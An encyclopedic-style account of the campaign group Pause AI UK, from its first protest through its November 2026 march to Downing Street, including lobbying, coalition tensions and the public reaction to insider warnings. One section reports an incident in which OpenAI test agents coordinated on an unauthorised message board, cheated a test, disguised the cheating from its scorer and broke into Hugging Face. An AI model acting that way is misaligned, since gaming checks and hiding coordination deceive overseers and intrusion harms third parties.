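# Pause AI UK's London march for a pause on advanced AI, 21 November 2026

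## Pause AI UK from its first protest to February 2026

On Saturday 21 November 2026, several hundred people marched through central London, from the BBC's headquarters to the gates of Downing Street, to demand a halt to the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The campaign group Pause AI UK organised the march. Its speakers urged the government to draw up stricter rules for AI, according to *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report on the march by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

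Pause AI UK is the British branch of Pause AI (also written PauseAI), an international campaign begun in 2023. The campaign wants governments to agree on a temporary stop to training AI systems more powerful than today's. The UK branch's first protest in London had two participants. By February 2026 it could help bring out about 300 people, but only alongside allies whose reasons for marching were quite different from its own.

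### The ideas behind the name

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. To train a system, a company runs an enormous amount of calculation over text and other data until the system can write, reason and program. The company then deploys the system, letting customers or the public use it. Under the pause in the group's name, companies would stop training systems more powerful than today's until governments had agreed on safeguards, but everyone could go on using existing systems.

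The campaigners worry most about superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, which the leading companies are trying to build. A modern AI system's behaviour emerges from training, so its makers cannot work out what it will do in a new situation just by reading its code. Alignment is the task of making a system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend. People can usually notice and correct an alignment failure in a weak system, but a superhuman system with the wrong goal might resist correction, and might be very good at it.

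That possibility is why people talk about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. In a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips ends up turning everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

### Founders, staff and money

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Around the same time Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur in the Dutch city of Utrecht, began gathering people online who wanted an international pause. The group became Pause AI, as the Indian magazine Shaastra reported, and dates its founding to May 2023. According to its November 2025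 newsletter, *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, Pause AI had 15 national chapters by then, with Canada, Serbia, Romania and India the latest to join.

Most of these chapters belong to a federation coordinated by Pause AI Global, whose chief executive is Maxime Fournes. It runs campaigns across countries and gives new chapters their initial funding, but the chapters become separate legal entities and raise their own money. The American group is not part of the federation and works with the others only informally.

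Joseph Miller directs the British branch. *How to Pause AI Development* (2025), an event listing on OxTalks, lists him at Reuben College, Oxford. He ran the branch mostly alone until about spring 2025. Matilda da Rui has since joined as deputy director, and volunteers have started local groups in several parts of the country.

Pause AI UK is still small. By mid-2026 Miller counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month to work behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. Most people at a march of 300 must therefore come from outside these groups. Staff and activities cost around £100,000 a year. Pause AI Global had paid all of that, but could promise funding only until the end of June 2026. In the months before that date, Miller was appealing for donors and had secured no money beyond it.

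Miller has also said that the branch is absolutely committed to non-violence and stays out of party politics by campaigning on one issue in neutral language. It aims for a more measured tone than most protest groups, partly because many of its members have never campaigned before. Miller regards their inexperience as an asset because it interests journalists and makes the group less intimidating to people who do not think of themselves as activists. He also values the group's name because it makes the demand harder to soften for the sake of a short-term ally, which campaigners are often tempted to do.

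The branch focuses on the dangers of human-level and superhuman AI and mostly leaves the harms of existing products to others. Miller expects job losses or autonomous weapons to motivate more people than extinction, because they are easier to picture. He treats those fears as serious in themselves and as a way to get people concerned about extinction.

Miller says a global campaign should put effort into Britain because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, OpenAI and Anthropic have their second-largest offices there, and the British government runs the largest public body for testing advanced AI, the AI Security Institute. London has also hosted larger Pause AI protests than any other city. Miller offers this as some evidence that the branch makes a difference, but concedes that there are countless other possible explanations.

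### From two people to a few dozen

Alistair Stewart, a fellow campaigner, organised the branch's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. "I showed up. There were just the two of us," Miller recalled in an interview for *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), an article in a local London newspaper. The earliest protest on Pause AI's own list took place at Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May 2023, and is presumably this one. If so, it was the first Pause AI protest anywhere, starting a day or so before one at OpenAI in San Francisco and a few days before one at Microsoft in Brussels.

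The same list includes a protest in Parliament Square on 8 June and three others in London between 29 June and 18 July. That autumn the group focused on the first AI Safety Summit. The British government had invited other governments and the AI companies to meet on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. Pause AI held protests in several countries on 21 October, calling on the delegates to put safety first and agree on a pause, and then protested at Bletchley Park on the summit's opening day. The organisers justified focusing on a summit by arguing that no country would slow down alone while its competitors carried on.

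Pause AI UK's early protests were frequent but small. When Miller began to give most of his time to the branch, around the spring of 2025, its biggest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, and no prominent politician or scientist had associated with it. Valentine Jones's *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI* reported that about 20 members met in Parliament Square in February of that year. Miller later called that turnout an anomaly and blamed himself, because he had been busy and had put in far less work than usual. His explanation is a reason for caution about all these early figures, since the time one organiser has available can halve a protest of a few dozen people.

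In June 2025 the branch held a conference in London for Pause AI volunteers from around the world. About 60 people came for training in organising and public speaking and for talks by guests from the AI safety field. On 30 June the branch returned to Google DeepMind to protest, this time with a specific complaint. Pause AI's sign-up page listed 100 people as planning to attend, and a journalist at Transformer, a publication about AI politics, later estimated that a few dozen came.

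### The letter to Demis Hassabis

The complaint went back to May 2024, when Google and other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, the successor to the one at Bletchley Park. Google agreed to test its models for safety before deploying them, with input from independent evaluators "as appropriate", to be open with the public about the testing, and to disclose whether and how outside bodies such as governments were involved.

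On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model so far, but it published no safety report with the model. Fortune (2025) reported in April that this also appeared to break an older promise, made at the White House in July 2023, to publish a report with every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. About a month after the release Google published a short "model card", a document describing a model and its tests. It gave no substantive detail about outside evaluation, and Google would not tell journalists whether the AI Security Institute had tested the model.

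After the June protest, Pause AI UK's volunteers emailed their members of Parliament and asked them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Pause AI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) appeared on 29 August with 63 signatories from more than ten parties. TIME reported the story first, and Fortune covered it the same day in Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025). Both gave the number of signatories as 60.

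Only 14 of the 63 people on the list were MPs, out of 650 in the House of Commons. Another 22 sat in the House of Lords, including two bishops, and the remaining 27 belonged to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The best-known names included Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on children's rights online.

The signatories made three requests of Google DeepMind:

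- to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever label the company gives it;
- to publish a timetable for the safety reports on all its future models;
- to state for each release which government agencies and independent testers took part, and when.

Google had at first labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", so it could argue that the release was not a deployment and that a promise about what happens before deployment did not yet apply. The first request answered that argument. The signatories said that a system anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

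The breach was less clear on outside testing, where "as appropriate" left Google to judge when to involve independent evaluators. Pause AI UK seems to have noticed this. An early version of its announcement for the June protest said Google had pledged to test its models with independent evaluators before release, while a later version said it had promised only to consider such evaluators' results as appropriate. The letter relies on the promise of openness, which was firmer. Google had undertaken to disclose how governments were involved, if at all, and then declined to answer when reporters asked. By Miller's account, TIME established that Google had not given the AI Security Institute access to the model before release.

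Some people who share the group's fears disliked the letter. One objection was that most of the danger arises before public release, when a company starts using a powerful new model internally, so a campaign for prompt reports at release focuses on something less important. A defender of the letter answered that the month's delay mattered because it suggested that the thorough pre-release testing Google had promised had not happened.

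A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Miller lists this among the letter's results. The timing is consistent with this, but Google may have had other reasons, and no public evidence connects the two events. The letter more clearly helped Pause AI UK, which now had working relations with politicians who had signed it.

### A screening and a debate in Parliament

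In October 2025 the branch tried to build on those relations by screening a documentary in the Houses of Parliament about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the state legislature passed and the governor vetoed. The British government had been delaying its own AI bill, and Miller spoke before the screening about what MPs could learn from the lobbying in California. Pause AI's newsletter made the event its headline. When a supporter later pressed him about attendance, Miller acknowledged that two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff had come from Parliament.

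The Westminster Hall debate on AI safety in December 2025, which Pause AI UK proposed and helped to organise, was a larger achievement. Westminster Hall is a second debating chamber of the House of Commons, where MPs can raise a subject at length and a minister has to reply, but MPs cannot pass or amend laws there. Pause AI UK sent a memo to every MP before the debate and drafted parts of some speeches. Several of the MPs who spoke had signed the letter to Hassabis.

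Asked how he knew this work had made a difference, Miller said he believed that the MPs Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam had used the group's notes. The clearest gain was with Mohamed, who tabled an amendment the group had written for a cyber security bill and asked for its advice when his turn came to ask questions in the Commons. Lake did not take up the amendment but stayed in touch.

Getting a debate held and shaping what three MPs said in it was a good result for a branch with 20 regular volunteers. At the end of 2025, the group's influence extended to getting its subject debated in a forum that could not make binding decisions.

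### The King's Cross march

On Saturday 28 February 2026, Pause AI UK protested again, this time with other groups, in an event called March Against the Machines. Its main partner was Pull the Plug, a new British group that campaigns against AI's current harms and for democratic control of the technology. Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, and the youth group Mad Youth Organise also took part. In its announcement, Pause AI promised a legal, non-violent march, arranged with the police and suitable for families.

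The marchers gathered on Pentonville Road, outside OpenAI's London office, and walked through the area around King's Cross station, stopping for speeches at the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, the fullest account of the day, describes them briefly halting traffic on a main road while diners in an expensive burger restaurant stared. Afterwards, many of the marchers gathered indoors for a meal and a discussion.

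Pause AI's own demand was that the head of each company declare support for "a pause in principle". Each would agree to stop if every other company and country stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked that all of them had. Because no company would have to stop alone, this condition addresses the industry's standard objection that doing so would hand the lead to a less careful rival.

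This makes the promise easier to obtain but less valuable, because the condition requires an international treaty, which no company can provide. Pause AI presented the declarations as a first step towards such a treaty. Hassabis had already said in an interview that he would support such a pause, and the organisers counted him as the first of three, with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic still to come. One marcher who backed the demand remembered Hassabis's answer as "I think so", and would have liked a firmer commitment.

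In Pause AI (2026), the press release for the march, Miller also complained that British ministers had promised to make AI safety a priority but had since produced neither legislation nor a consultation.

Estimates of the crowd vary widely. Transformer put it at about 300 at its peak, and the press release said "more than 300". Pull the Plug estimated 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a hostile Spectator column, put the opening rally at 100 activists, which could fit the other figures if people joined later. A volunteer who wrote *March Against the Machines* (2026) for the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion UK remembered "thousands", far more than any other account gives.

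Miller regarded 300 as highly uncertain because the crowd had become too big for an organiser to see all at once, and people arrive and leave throughout. He also thought that some of the 300 should be counted as Pull the Plug's supporters, who would not have come for Pause AI alone. The best possible estimate is probably about 300 at the busiest moment and up to 500 over the day.

Those numbers supported the organisers' description of the march as the largest protest yet held specifically about AI, though earlier AI protests had been small and London regularly sees marches hundreds of times as large for other causes. The turnout was several times that of the previous June, and reporters came from the Wall Street Journal, the Independent and MIT Technology Review.

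### Two kinds of worry in one march

People who campaign about AI have long fallen into two camps that do not much like each other. The AI safety camp worries chiefly about what more powerful systems may do, including causing human extinction. The AI ethics camp worries about what existing systems already do to workers, artists, children and people who lose out from automated decisions. Each camp has tended to regard the other as a distraction. Ethics campaigners say that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting today, while safety campaigners reply that present harms are real but humanity will survive them.

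Pull the Plug comes from the ethics side. Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped found Extinction Rebellion, set it up at the end of 2025. Its campaign page, *Let People Control AI*, lists its grievances as misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work to train language models, environmental damage from data centres, and harm that falls most heavily on groups that already have little power. The group's main remedy is the citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence and then decide. Pull the Plug wants these assemblies' decisions on AI to bind the government.

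The case for marching together was partly that neither camp could fill a street alone. Lurken also argued to Transformer that people can talk about both how AI affects them now and unlikely but very serious events later, without setting one against the other. Fournes told the crowd outside Google DeepMind, "We do not agree on everything", and said that people with quite different concerns had all concluded that AI should slow down.

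The crowd confirmed the first half of that. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came because they believed AI companies were copying their work to replace them. One had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Many others brought up the water and electricity that data centres use. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, gave a speech about corporate power that hardly mentioned AI. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that existing models could do anything catastrophic, but said his main worry was that he might end up as one of Bostrom's paperclips.

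The reporter from Transformer also asked marchers about a quarrel between Anthropic and the American defence department over the military use of AI. Although it filled the news that week, the marchers who were asked had not been following it. This encouraged the organisers, because it meant that the call had reached well beyond the people who already read about AI every day.

It is unclear what share of the protesters each group brought. Miller described the two main groups as equally represented, while one participant guessed from the online sign-ups that Pull the Plug's people outnumbered Pause AI's by about three to one. Sign-ups on one platform are a weak guide, and the organisers' impression is not neutral. The split matters for judging the growth of Pause AI UK, which had never before shared a protest of this size with another group.

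The two sides agree on slowing AI down but disagree about how powerful and beneficial it will be. Supporters of a pause generally believe that AI will become enormously powerful, and may well expect it to do a great deal of good if people can keep control of it. Many on the ethics side think its power is exaggerated and its benefits are slight. In the blog post *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, a marcher who shared this second view complained of hearing far too much "AI hype" from the speakers. The writer considered warnings about all-powerful machines a form of advertising for the companies that make them, and the worst possible basis for a popular front.

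A marcher from the safety side had the opposite complaint. He had joined his first protest because he expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, but felt he had lent his presence to a general protest against big technology firms. One speech was about monopoly power, which he thought beside the point because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a monopoly. Another objected to nuclear power for data centres, which he saw no reason to oppose. Pause AI UK aims for a measured tone but could not impose it on a shared march. A chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement especially annoyed him, and it set off a long argument in the group's own chat about whether such language helped. The critics of the word seem to have won.

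The two groups also differ on remedies. After the march the coalition issued a joint statement, which MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) summarised as calling for the government to back binding citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions, and for a global pause on frontier research. These demands could conflict, since a citizens' assembly with real power might decide against a pause. A treaty between governments could halt frontier training but leave nearly everything on Pull the Plug's list untouched, because the systems already in offices, schools and benefit departments would keep running.

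The day ended with a discussion. People sat around tables in small groups, talked about what they feared from AI and what to do about it, and then reported to the room. At one table of six, three were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. The only thing everyone at another table fully agreed on was that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. When someone summarised all the reports at the end, extinction came first in a long list.

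Some of the safety campaigners thought the alliance had done little harm. One full-time Pause AI volunteer argued afterwards that the crowd had grown with little damage to the message, and that people who first fear losing control over their own working lives may later fear the same for humanity. The two groups remained separate, and in the winter of 2026 they called protests for different days, Pause AI UK on 21 November and Pull the Plug on 5 December, both starting from the BBC.

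## The warnings of summer and autumn 2026 that brought in new supporters

Between the King's Cross march in February 2026 and the call for another in November, two events brought the idea of an AI catastrophe to people who had never heard of Pause AI. In July, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and a senior colleague who was staying at the company publicly agreed with him.

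### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident began with a test of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on computers with little supervision. OpenAI wanted to know how good its agents were at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the company ran tens of thousands of them on a very hard test, and each was supposed to work alone. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular website for sharing AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. When OpenAI released its own account in August, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had not known about the break-in while it was happening.

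OpenAI also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and read transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment. METR (2026) credited OpenAI with sharing more data in mid-August, after the investigators pointed out gaps in their data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and Greenblatt (2026) posted a summary under the same title the next day.

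On 8 July, an agent that had concluded it could not solve its task honestly set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within a few hours, more than 50 other agents had posted there. About 1,200 eventually used the board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. They soon found a way to cheat on the whole test. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they put much effort into disguising the cheating and finding out how the scorer worked. Some agents deliberately ended their own attempts so that the others could learn from what happened. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort.

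The investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that the most common aim of the break-in was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it. Some agents had wanted to steal the solutions to the test, which was the motive given in early reports such as The Decoder's July article *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators rarely saw signs that an agent wanted to deceive people.

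This makes the episode less sinister than machines plotting against humans, but it was a clear alignment failure. OpenAI had wanted agents that were good at a task, but the ones it trained would go to great lengths for a good score. The scale of the agents' cooperation also surprised people who study such failures professionally. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalled seeing reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other and assuming they were probably a garbled account of something ordinary.

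The well-known figures of 1,200 and 700 cover only 7 to 13 July, because OpenAI limited the investigation to that week and to the agents' behaviour. The investigation did not cover how good the company's safeguards were or how far the intrusion went. OpenAI had already disclosed at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems had continued after 13 July.

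### Two posts by Anthropic researchers

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. He and his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, each wrote a different version of the warning that followed. Some press reports of it centre on Coxon and others on Hubinger.

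Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced statements by Coxon and Hubinger. Coxon wrote that the people developing the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Only Hubinger gave a probability, writing "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

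Coxon's period therefore ends in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts decades, while Hubinger's runs until September 2036. Coxon gave no probability. He was reporting that people in the industry thought extinction by then was possible, which is a much weaker claim than that they expected it. Hubinger's number was his own, and Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* pointed out that it was not an official company estimate.

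Journalists soon mixed the two statements. Ten days later, Foot referred in the Westminster Extra to warnings of "a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade". Neither man had written that. The phrase combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date, which puts the same risk into less than half the time. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* gave Coxon the longer period in its headline but quoted his actual words underneath. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) kept the statements separate.

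Reports also differ on when Coxon and Hubinger posted. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* dated Coxon's post to Wednesday, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* said Hubinger replied the day after it. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, an American campaign page that links to the original posts, dates both to 8 September. Axios, writing on the 9th, said they had appeared the night before. The time difference probably explains the discrepancy, since it is already past midnight in Britain when someone posts in the American evening.

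A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years", and that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Marks works on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

The three men offered little argument for these estimates in their short posts. Coxon feared future systems that could improve themselves, act more and more independently, and acquire money and other resources. According to The Next Web's summary, he considered his colleagues' safety work too weak for the competitive pressure around it, though he did not dismiss it as fake. Researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. Coxon thought private companies should not make such a decision alone, and he said he was leaving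 the industry altogether.

### From X to the British news

Fortune (2026) noted that researchers had fairly commonly resigned from AI companies with dire warnings, although most of the earlier criticism had been aimed at OpenAI, and Anthropic had long presented itself as the company most concerned about safety. This warning was unusual because people who still worked at Anthropic supported it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) judged that Hubinger's reply had made the warning far more explosive. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and was not clearly on track to have one.

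Coxon's post had over 110 million views by 9 September and, according to Fortune (2026), over 150 million a day later. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people who saw it was certainly much lower, but few statements about AI safety can have reached as many. In Britain the story appeared in outlets that share very few readers: City AM, a business newspaper for London's financial district; Novara Media, a left-wing website; and PinkNews, which covers gay and transgender affairs.

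More warnings followed almost daily. On 10 September Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who had been at OpenAI for five years, wrote that AI might kill everyone and "we need to slow down". That week Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety (Fortune, 2026). By 12 September more than 70 British parliamentarians were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026).

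On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, and proposing that companies and countries plan the slowdown together. Two days later Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, named losing control of the future to AI as one of two ways progress could go very badly. In February, Pause AI had been trying to get both men to support a pause in principle. Neither statement went that far, and Altman's only described a danger to avoid. But Amodei's call for a slowdown came much closer than anything the marchers at King's Cross had obtained from him.

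### Downing Street, 15 September

Pause AI was well placed to react when Coxon posted his resignation on 8 September, because it had just held PauseCon, its training event for volunteers, in London. PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2026* advertised a weekend of workshops on building local groups, social media and digital organising, with a canvassing session for practice, followed by a panel with British politicians on Monday 7 September.

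A week later, on Tuesday 15 September, Pause AI UK demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) put the protest on Wednesday the 16th. Tuesday is more likely, because Foot, who interviewed Miller at the protest for a local newspaper that covers Westminster, gave that day.

Laiba Rehman, a Pause AI volunteer, had suspended her astrophysics studies at the University of Leicester to work on AI safety. According to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, she helped to organise an emergency protest after Coxon's resignation, presumably this one. She thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years, and told the magazine that she cries about it a few times a week. Photographs that Pause AI UK supplied for the article show protesters at a demonstration holding up a "Wheel of P(doom)", named after the slang term for a person's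 estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Its segments include "Everyone Dies", "Humans Obsolete" and "We're OK".

Miller told Foot that 10 per cent was "somewhat optimistic" if companies did not pause. He did not expect extinction himself, but only because he thought people would realise how dangerous the technology was and stop developing it. After that summer's news about Hugging Face, he said, one could imagine a swarm of agents taking down power plants or compromising the banking system.

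Miller said the group had grown fairly steadily for three years, on an exponential curve like AI's, but that this had changed in the previous week. "Suddenly the message clicks," he said, and "huge numbers of people" were joining for the first time.

Foot made the larger claim that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in recent days. He stated this as fact, without attributing it to Miller or anyone else, although the number presumably came from the campaign. Signing up could mean signing a petition, joining a mailing list or becoming a member, all of which take a minute online and don't commit anyone to marching. The number could also cover the international campaign as well as the British branch. Still, 1 per cent of 20,000 people would be 200, twice the number that Miller had thought a few months earlier he could rely on to turn up.

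Foot attributed the surge to the stories of rogue agents hacking companies and to the extinction warnings. The timing suggests the warnings had more effect. The break-in had been public since July and the investigators' report since late August, but Miller dated the change to the week of Coxon's post. The hacking may have contributed more indirectly, by making the warnings easier to believe. Someone who read in September that AI might escape human control could remember reading in August that 700 agents had joined an attack their makers knew nothing about.

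### The suspicion of marketing

Many people suspected that the warnings were a form of advertising. A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is powerful, and investors may pay more attention to the power than to the danger. Some critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would suit them, as the dominant companies, and hold back newcomers. Foot reported another theory, that the announcements were political brinkmanship between superpowers. A marcher at King's Cross had complained in February that Pause AI's own speakers were repeating the industry's hype.

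Coxon had anticipated the charge and wrote in his post that it was "not a marketing stunt". He gave a better answer the next day, when he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have owned any of the shares that were part of his pay. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. That rules out the most obvious financial motive in his case. The same motive could still apply to Hubinger and Marks, who still worked for the company, but publicly admitting that it had no plan for controlling its future products would be an odd way to promote the company.

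The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport was critical on different grounds. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from AI that would improve itself out of control. Three years later that had not happened. Insiders can be sincere and still be wrong about timing, so evidence of Coxon's honesty does little to support the date he gave. Newport was more shocked by the current employees' replies than by the resignation. Axios' own editors conceded that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen models the public had not.

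At Downing Street, Miller said it was "totally understandable" that people might suspect the warnings were a bizarre marketing stunt, and that he wished they were a hoax. He thought they were genuine because many of the world's leading scientists agree that the risk exists. This is a reasonable reply to the suspicion about motives, because scientists outside the companies do not profit when Anthropic's valuation rises. It does not rule out a milder suspicion, that the companies' staff believe what they say and the companies benefit from it anyway.

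Even that milder form has less force against Pause AI than against the companies. Repeating an insider's warning may well help advertise the product, but Pause AI UK was using the warning to demand that the companies stop building its successor.

### The King's appeal

Two days after the protest, on 17 September, King Charles III brought about 30 technology executives, policymakers and researchers to Dumfries House in Ayrshire, the headquarters of his charity. The guests included Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer. Anthropic also sent a representative. Coxon's post and the protest both affected how people heard the King's speech, though neither can have prompted the meeting, since one of this kind takes far longer than a week to arrange.

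In a speech quoted in ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026), he told his guests that he found the development of AI "both intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure" and asked whether the world did not need "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". According to Stan's *We will not lose control of our destiny* (2026), he praised AI's capacity to save lives through medicine, but said its own creators were increasingly warning that it might develop "darker capacities" and perhaps even take life. He said people who valued humanity were anxiously seeking reassurance that "we will not lose control of our destiny, or our souls".

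Headlines stressed the phrase "existential dangers", which the King had used about AI "falling into the wrong hands", a fear of people misusing the technology. His remarks about control and destiny were closer to Pause AI's concern. He wanted the companies to consider what principles should guide AI development and to build international cooperation centred on safety, but he did not ask for a pause.

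The executives made no public commitments that day. Hassabis said artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, was a few years away, and Friar called for joint work on safety. Huang, who had criticised the calls to slow down, said each company should develop its technology safely and hold back any product that was not ready. His answer assumes that a company can tell this in time, but OpenAI had not noticed its agents attacking Hugging Face. The only formal result came in December, when the King and technology leaders met again and unveiled a set of principles, as The New Indian Express' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported.

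The speech was useful to the campaigners mainly because the head of state gave it. He expressed a fear much like theirs to leaders of the companies they had been protesting against, although he had no power to act on it.

### Towards a march in November

The September protest was a quick response to the news. Pause AI UK planned a larger event for late November, more than two months after Coxon's post. The February march had gone between company offices, but this one would go to the government, ending at the gates where the group had protested in September.

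The delay gave the branch time to turn online sign-ups into marchers, but it also put the march long after the week when, as Miller put it, the story was "all over the news". Campaigning and coverage continued in the meantime. American groups called a national walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now" and quoted Coxon and Hubinger on their campaign page. Huck published its long feature on British and other opponents of AI on 29 October.

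Miller had set a standard for judging the turnout before these warnings. *One year of PauseAI UK*, his review from June 2026, discusses a scenario in which the group's protests double in size every seven months until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a global pause. One sceptical reader calculated that February's 300 marchers would become 600 by October. The same growth rate gives a little over 700 by 21 November, without allowing for the autumn's warnings or tens of thousands of new names. However, the 300 came from a march shared with Pull the Plug.

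## The march of 21 November 2026: route, turnout and coverage

The marchers met outside the BBC's headquarters in Portland Place, near Oxford Circus, and walked to the gates of Downing Street, where the prime minister lives and works. The most direct route is about a mile and a half. Behlül Çetinkaya of the Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı reported that speakers warned the crowd about the risks of AI's rapid development. The protest ended when the marchers reached the gates.

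Most of what is known about the day comes from a handful of short articles in the foreign press. These include no speakers' names or starting time, and no mention of police, arrests, disorder or anyone from the government coming out to meet the marchers. Serious trouble outside Downing Street would probably have made the news, so the march was presumably peaceful. For the King's Cross march in February, PauseAI (2026) issued a press release with a head count and quotations from Joseph Miller. No announcement or press release for the November march has turned up, so the organisers' own account is missing, along with any estimate they made of the crowd.

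Çetinkaya noted the wording of four placards in Turkish, so the English versions here are guesses. One probably read "Mind the AI safety gap", after the recorded warning on the London Underground, and another "It's not too late to regulate". The other two were something like "The dumbest way to die" and "Stop while we have a purpose". None of the four insulted anyone, which is relevant given the argument in February over the chant about "techbros".

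### The marchers who spoke to reporters

Burak Bir interviewed three marchers for Anadolu Ajansı's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* ("The risk of human extinction"), which the agency's Albanian edition published on 24 November. The three presumably spoke in English, so the Albanian text does not preserve their exact words.

Chris, 33, who gave only his first name, told Bir that the leading companies' systems were improving at a fantastic rate. He feared that within a year or two they might go straight past human-level AI to something far more powerful, which could wipe people out if it did not share their values. He conceded twice that this sounded like science fiction, but said he believed it because many experts were issuing the same warning. He wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems until people could do it safely. He called cyber security a massive and important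 problem, but a different one.

Josh, 24, said an AI cleverer than all humans would be a danger to everyone on the planet. Alastair, 60, thought humanity would probably lose control of the technology and that extinction was the worst case. He called the competition between companies a crazy race that nobody would win, and wanted international regulation to stop it.

*Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, an article by Arianna Hernández in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, cites a fourth marcher, who is unnamed. This person said that AI models were getting out of control and that the world needed a ban on superintelligence like the international one on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damaged the ozone layer.

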